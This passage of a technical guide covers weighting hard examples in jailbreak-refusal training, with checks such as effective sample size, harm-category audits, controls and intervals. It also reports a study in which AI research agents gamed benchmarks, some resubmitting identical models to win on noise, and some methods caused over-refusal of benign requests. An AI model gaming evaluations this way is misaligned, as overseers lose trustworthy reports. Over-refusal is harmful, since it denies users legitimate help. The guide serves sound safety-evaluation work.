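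The evidence on forgetting is less direct. Yu and colleagues define forgetting as a rise in a prompt's success rate after its discovery, but they report only the rate against the final model. A high final rate could therefore mean that the model lost a fix or that it never learned one. Without replay, the final rate was higher for prompts found earlier, at 24.5% for those from around step 100, 20.1% for those from step 200 and 12.8% for those from step 300, which suggests forgetting. With replay, all three rates were between 7% and 8.2%.

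The ablation supports replaying stored prompts in general. It does not show that the prior, the decay or Thompson sampling improves on choosing those prompts at random, because none of the published versions replays them at random.

Careful estimation also cannot correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time. If the judge classifies every answer about shooting a wedding with a camera as advice on weapons, a prompt on that subject will fail each test, its estimated failure rate will rise towards 1, and the program will keep replaying it.

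## Checking whether the weights have gone to outliers

The training loss can keep falling while the weights concentrate on bad examples, and so can the ASR if the same judge scored the prompts and the final test. The checks below start with those that need only the list of weights and end with those that need several extra training runs.

### Effective sample size

The quickest check is the effective sample size,

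$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If the gradients of single examples varied independently with variance $\sigma^2$, their weighted average would have variance $\sigma^2/n_{\mathrm{eff}}$, the same as an equally weighted average of $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ examples. $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is $N$ when all $N$ weights are equal and 1 when a single example has all the weight.

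The table gives it for several rules on the invented dataset of 1,000 examples.

| Rule | Effective sample size | Mislabelled share of weight |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1,000 | 2% |
| Exponential weights, $\eta = 0.5$ | 653 | 12% |
| Just Train Twice, factor 10 | 331 | 10.5% |
| Focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | 120 | 25.5% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 100 | 20% |
| CVaR after trimming the top 2% | 98 | 0% |
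| Exponential weights, $\eta = 1$ | 96 | 45% |

The last three rules have nearly the same effective sample size, but the mislabelled share ranges from 0% to 45%. A low effective sample size shows that training depends on few examples, but not whether those examples are good. It can also overstate how many distinct examples training depends on, because forty prompts built on one jailbreak template count as forty examples.

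Recomputing the effective sample size without the heaviest examples shows how many of them are keeping it low. Under exponential weights with $\eta = 1$, leaving out the 20 heaviest raises it from 96 to 677. Those 20 are worth inspecting before training, since 1,000 weighted draws would include each of them about 22 times.

### Weight by category of harm

The next step is to compare each harm category's share of the total weight with its share of the examples. Suppose the invented dataset has ten categories of 100 examples and the keyword filter put all 20 wrong labels in the weapons category. Exponential weights with $\eta = 1$ would then give that category 48% of the weight, though it has only 10% of the examples.

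Wrong labels are much harder to detect when they are spread evenly across categories. If every category has two of them and all 80 hard valid examples concern malware, malware gets 20% of the weight and each other category gets 9%. This looks like a sensible response to a weakness in malware, but 45% of the weight is still on wrong labels. Computing the effective sample size within each category exposes the problem. The result is about 31 for malware but only 8 for each of the other nine categories, where two examples hold about half the weight.

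Category totals can't distinguish a real weakness from a labelling error that affects the whole category, so someone has to read the examples.

### Reading the 50 heaviest examples

In the invented dataset, the 50 heaviest examples under exponential weights with $\eta = 1$ hold half of the total weight. Of these, 20 are mislabelled and 30 are hard but valid. One person working at the pace of the students who relabelled WildGuardMix could read all 50 in under an hour.

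The reader should ask the same questions as in the audit before training, and also whether other users are likely to send something similar. The developer should then count the bad examples and add up their weight. Here they make up 40% of the list but have 89% of its weight.

The 50 examples with the highest weights are not a random sample, so their error rate doesn't apply to the rest of the data. Reading them also can't show whether an unusual prompt, such as a burglary request written in couplets, is a one-off. Searching the dataset and any user logs for similar prompts gives some evidence.

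### Whether heavy examples become lighter

Once training starts, the developer can record the losses of the 50 heaviest examples at every checkpoint. If the weights are recomputed during training, a fall in the effective sample size can be a warning. In the invented dataset, it falls from 96 to 78 once the model has learned the 80 hard valid examples, because the 20 mislabelled ones stay heavy. A list of heaviest examples that barely changes between checkpoints is also a warning that the examples may conflict with the rest of the data or that the model may be unable to learn them.

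A return to 1,000 is no proof of success, because memorised errors lose their extra weight too. To check for memorisation, the developer can write two or three new versions of each heavy prompt and keep them out of training:

- If the model also handles another burglary request in couplets, it has learned something general.
- If it handles only the original, it has probably memorised the prompt.
- If it now refuses to say which lens suits a wedding reception, it has learned the error of the keyword filter and is applying it to new questions.

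### A control and a test set

Almost any safety training lowers the ASR, so the weighted model needs to be compared with a control, not just the original model. If the developer selected hard examples, the control is a model trained on an equal number of examples drawn at random from the same pool. Both runs should use the same targets and number of updates, with the examples in shuffled order. If the developer kept all the data and changed only the weights, a good control is a run with the weights shuffled among the harmful prompts. Shuffling preserves the effective sample size and the total weight on refusals, so any remaining difference comes from which examples got the large weights.

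The test set should hold out whole families of prompts. If a dataset has 40 prompts built on one template, a random 10% split puts about 36 in training and four in the test, and a model that has memorised the template passes those four. Holding out all 40 prompts shows whether the model has learned more than the template. A developer who can't leave any family out of the final training can hold out one at a time in a series of trial runs, then train the final model on everything.

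The test also needs benign prompts with adversarial framing, because much of the over-refusal in the hard-versus-random experiment did not appear on plain harmless prompts. It needs to measure general ability too.

### An interval for the gap between two runs

In that experiment, the 8B model had an ASR of 5.1% after Hard-Mixed training and 7.9% after Random-Mixed. Gupta and colleagues publish no intervals and don't give the number of test prompts, but WildJailbreak's test set has 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts. If they used all of them, the standard error of the gap is

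$$\sqrt{\frac{0.051 \times 0.949}{2000} + \frac{0.079 \times 0.921}{2000}} \approx 0.0078.$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so the interval for the gap of 2.8 percentage points is about 1.3 to 4.3. With only 200 prompts and the same rates, it would be −2.0 to 7.6.

This formula treats the two sets of answers as independent, but both models answered the same prompts. If $b$ is the number of prompts on which only the Random-Mixed model failed and $c$ the number on which only the Hard-Mixed model failed, the standard error for $n$ prompts is

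$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

The two rates correspond to 158 and 102 failures. If the models shared 51 failures, $b$ would be 107 and $c$ would be 51, and the interval would narrow to between 1.6 and 4.0. The published rates don't show how many failures the models shared, so the wider interval is safer to use. Even the wider interval is too narrow if many test prompts are close variants of one another.

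Both intervals estimate how the rates of two particular trained models would differ on more prompts of the same kind, so they leave out variation between training runs. To judge whether hard selection works, a developer also needs to know how the gap might change if both models were trained again. If the ASR has a standard deviation of $s$ percentage points from run to run, the standard error of the gap between two single runs becomes $\sqrt{0.78^2 + 2s^2}$ points, and the interval would include zero for any $s$ above about 0.85. That much variation is realistic, since Yu and colleagues measured 0.7 points for DACE and 1.6 for *MAGIC* on WildJailbreak.

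Training with several seeds reduces this uncertainty, but adding test prompts doesn't. With $s = 1$, the interval runs from −0.4 to 6.0 for one run of each kind, and from about 0.8 to 4.8 when each kind is averaged over five runs. Each new seed should also come with a new random half for the control, because a single draw may be unusually good or bad. The similar gap on the 3B model is some evidence that the result on the 8B model wasn't luck, but it doesn't replace repeated runs.

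### When agents optimise safety benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) shows what can happen when developers choose training methods by their test scores. In this large study, which like A3 came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to fix problems such as deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked in parallel on each of ten problems for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received its scores on three to five benchmarks.

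The score on each benchmark is the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\mathrm{closed}(b) = \frac{\mathrm{score}_b - \mathrm{baseline}_b}{1 - \mathrm{baseline}_b}.$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. If it doesn't improve the third benchmark at all, the geometric mean is zero. A developer could score held-out families of harmful prompts in the same way, so that neglecting one family lowers the score sharply even if another improves a lot.

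The geometric mean is less practical for a long list of families, because a single family without improvement reduces the whole score to zero. Chen and colleagues scored ten problems at once, and many were already close to the safe end of the scale. They therefore switched to the geometric mean over the problems that improved, multiplied by the share of problems that improved.

They also kept one benchmark for each problem hidden from the agents. It tested the same kind of failure in a new subject area, scenario or format. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems.

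### Optimising a single benchmark

Optimising for several benchmarks at once seems to have been important for this result. When the agents optimised for only one test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model processes), the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other prompt injection tests, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

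A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave similar results. There were three teams of eight agents, and each team optimised a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongReject. On benchmarks that a team had not optimised, the average change for its best method was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack success rate (ASR) measured on the same kind of prompts as the training data could be misleading in the same way, although these agents never saw the test examples.

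Methods that caused over-refusal also looked better when judged on a single benchmark. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model refuse too many benign requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. On StrongReject, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of benign requests, below the required 58%.

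### Tests that are too easy to pass

The study's capability test shows how a small sample can cause a test to miss real damage. The study rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% interval on a benchmark lay entirely below the original model's interval. With 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, a method could lower a score by up to about 11 to 13 percentage points and still pass. All ten reported methods lowered scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output, and five did so by 9.5 to 12.0 points.

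Checking whether two intervals overlap misses some drops that an interval for the difference would detect. For two intervals of equal width, the difference becomes significant at about 71% of the drop needed to separate them, which here is roughly 8 to 9 points. By that standard, the five largest drops on IFEval would probably have counted as significant. If only statistically significant drops count as failures, a test with fewer questions is easier to pass, so a developer should decide in advance how large a drop is acceptable and use enough questions to rule out a larger one.

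### The best of many attempts

The agents produced about 150 scored methods for most problems, and the highest score is biased upwards. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had independent random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would appear about 8 points better than it was. If a developer tries many temperatures, caps and seeds and publishes the best run, its score has the same bias on a smaller scale.

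Some agents exploited this noise. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, 26 of them for resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. One of these resubmissions reached the top three for its problem, though the method was already effective.

The remedy is to measure the chosen model again on data that wasn't used to choose it. The researchers compared the leading methods on the hidden benchmark and chose the best one for further testing, which made that benchmark part of the selection. They then tested the chosen method with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the result from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

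On deception, a method near the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 on Petri and the winner 5.7, compared with 7.5 for the untrained model. On prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. The later part of the search therefore made little difference to Petri scores. Random error in the benchmark scores may be one reason, but Chen and colleagues audited too few methods to tell (four per problem).

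### Hard examples in the same study

The study does not have a separate category for giving hard examples more weight in its breakdown of the 1,601 methods, so it provides no score for that approach. The category with the most similar name, "hard negatives and adversarial wrappers", covers 41% of the methods but is about ways of disguising prompts.

One proposal from a human researcher did select hard examples. To stop Gemma-2-2B from contradicting its own beliefs under pressure, the researcher suggested sampling two or three responses to each prompt, favouring prompts on which the model gave in, and training it on its own honest answers. The researcher would also include about a quarter as many control prompts that apply pressure towards the truth, so that the model doesn't learn to contradict every user. The proposal calls the selection "a budget heuristic, not a guarantee of larger gains".

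Chen and colleagues call this the best human idea for deception but don't state its score in the text. Chen, Wen and Kirchner plot the human ideas in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, another version of the study, and label two scores for deception, 51% and 68%. The proposal probably scored one of these, depending on whether "best" includes ideas that failed the capability test. The best agent-written method reached 82% without selecting hard prompts. It paired true and false statements in otherwise identical prompts, so that the model could decide whether to correct a statement only by whether it was true.

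This comparison doesn't show that hard selection is worse. The two methods differ in many ways, the human researcher had no chance to revise the idea after seeing results, and nobody tested the proposal with randomly selected prompts.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely causes | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| The effective sample size is very low | Unbounded or compounding weights | Cap the weights, lower $\eta$, or start from equal weights at each update |
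| One category has far more weight than its share of examples | A real weakness, or a labelling error across the category | Read its heaviest examples, then correct the labels or collect more data |
| Category shares look normal, but the effective sample size within categories is tiny | A few outliers in each category | Read those examples, or weight whole groups |
| Many of the 50 heaviest examples have wrong targets | Label noise, or a judge that missed harmful responses | Correct the targets, or trim the highest losses |
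| Heavy examples keep a high loss | Conflicting labels, an unsettled policy, or too little capacity | Settle the policy, remove the examples, or use a more capable model |
| The loss falls on heavy examples but not on new versions of them | Memorisation | Train for fewer passes, lower the cap, or add varied examples of the same kind |
| The random control does equally well | Hardness adds nothing, the ASR is already near zero, or the weights have lost their effect | Use a harder test or a shorter run, and drop the weights if there is still no gain |
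| The ASR falls on a random test split but not on held-out families | Narrow coverage | Search for new kinds of failure and add them to the data |
| The ASR falls while refusal of adversarially framed benign prompts rises | The model refuses a style | Add harmless prompts in that style, with similar weight |
| The gain disappears under another judge | The model has learned the first judge's errors | Check responses by hand and use separate judges for training and testing |
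| The gap changes size or sign between seeds | Variation between training runs | Run more seeds and report the average, not the best |
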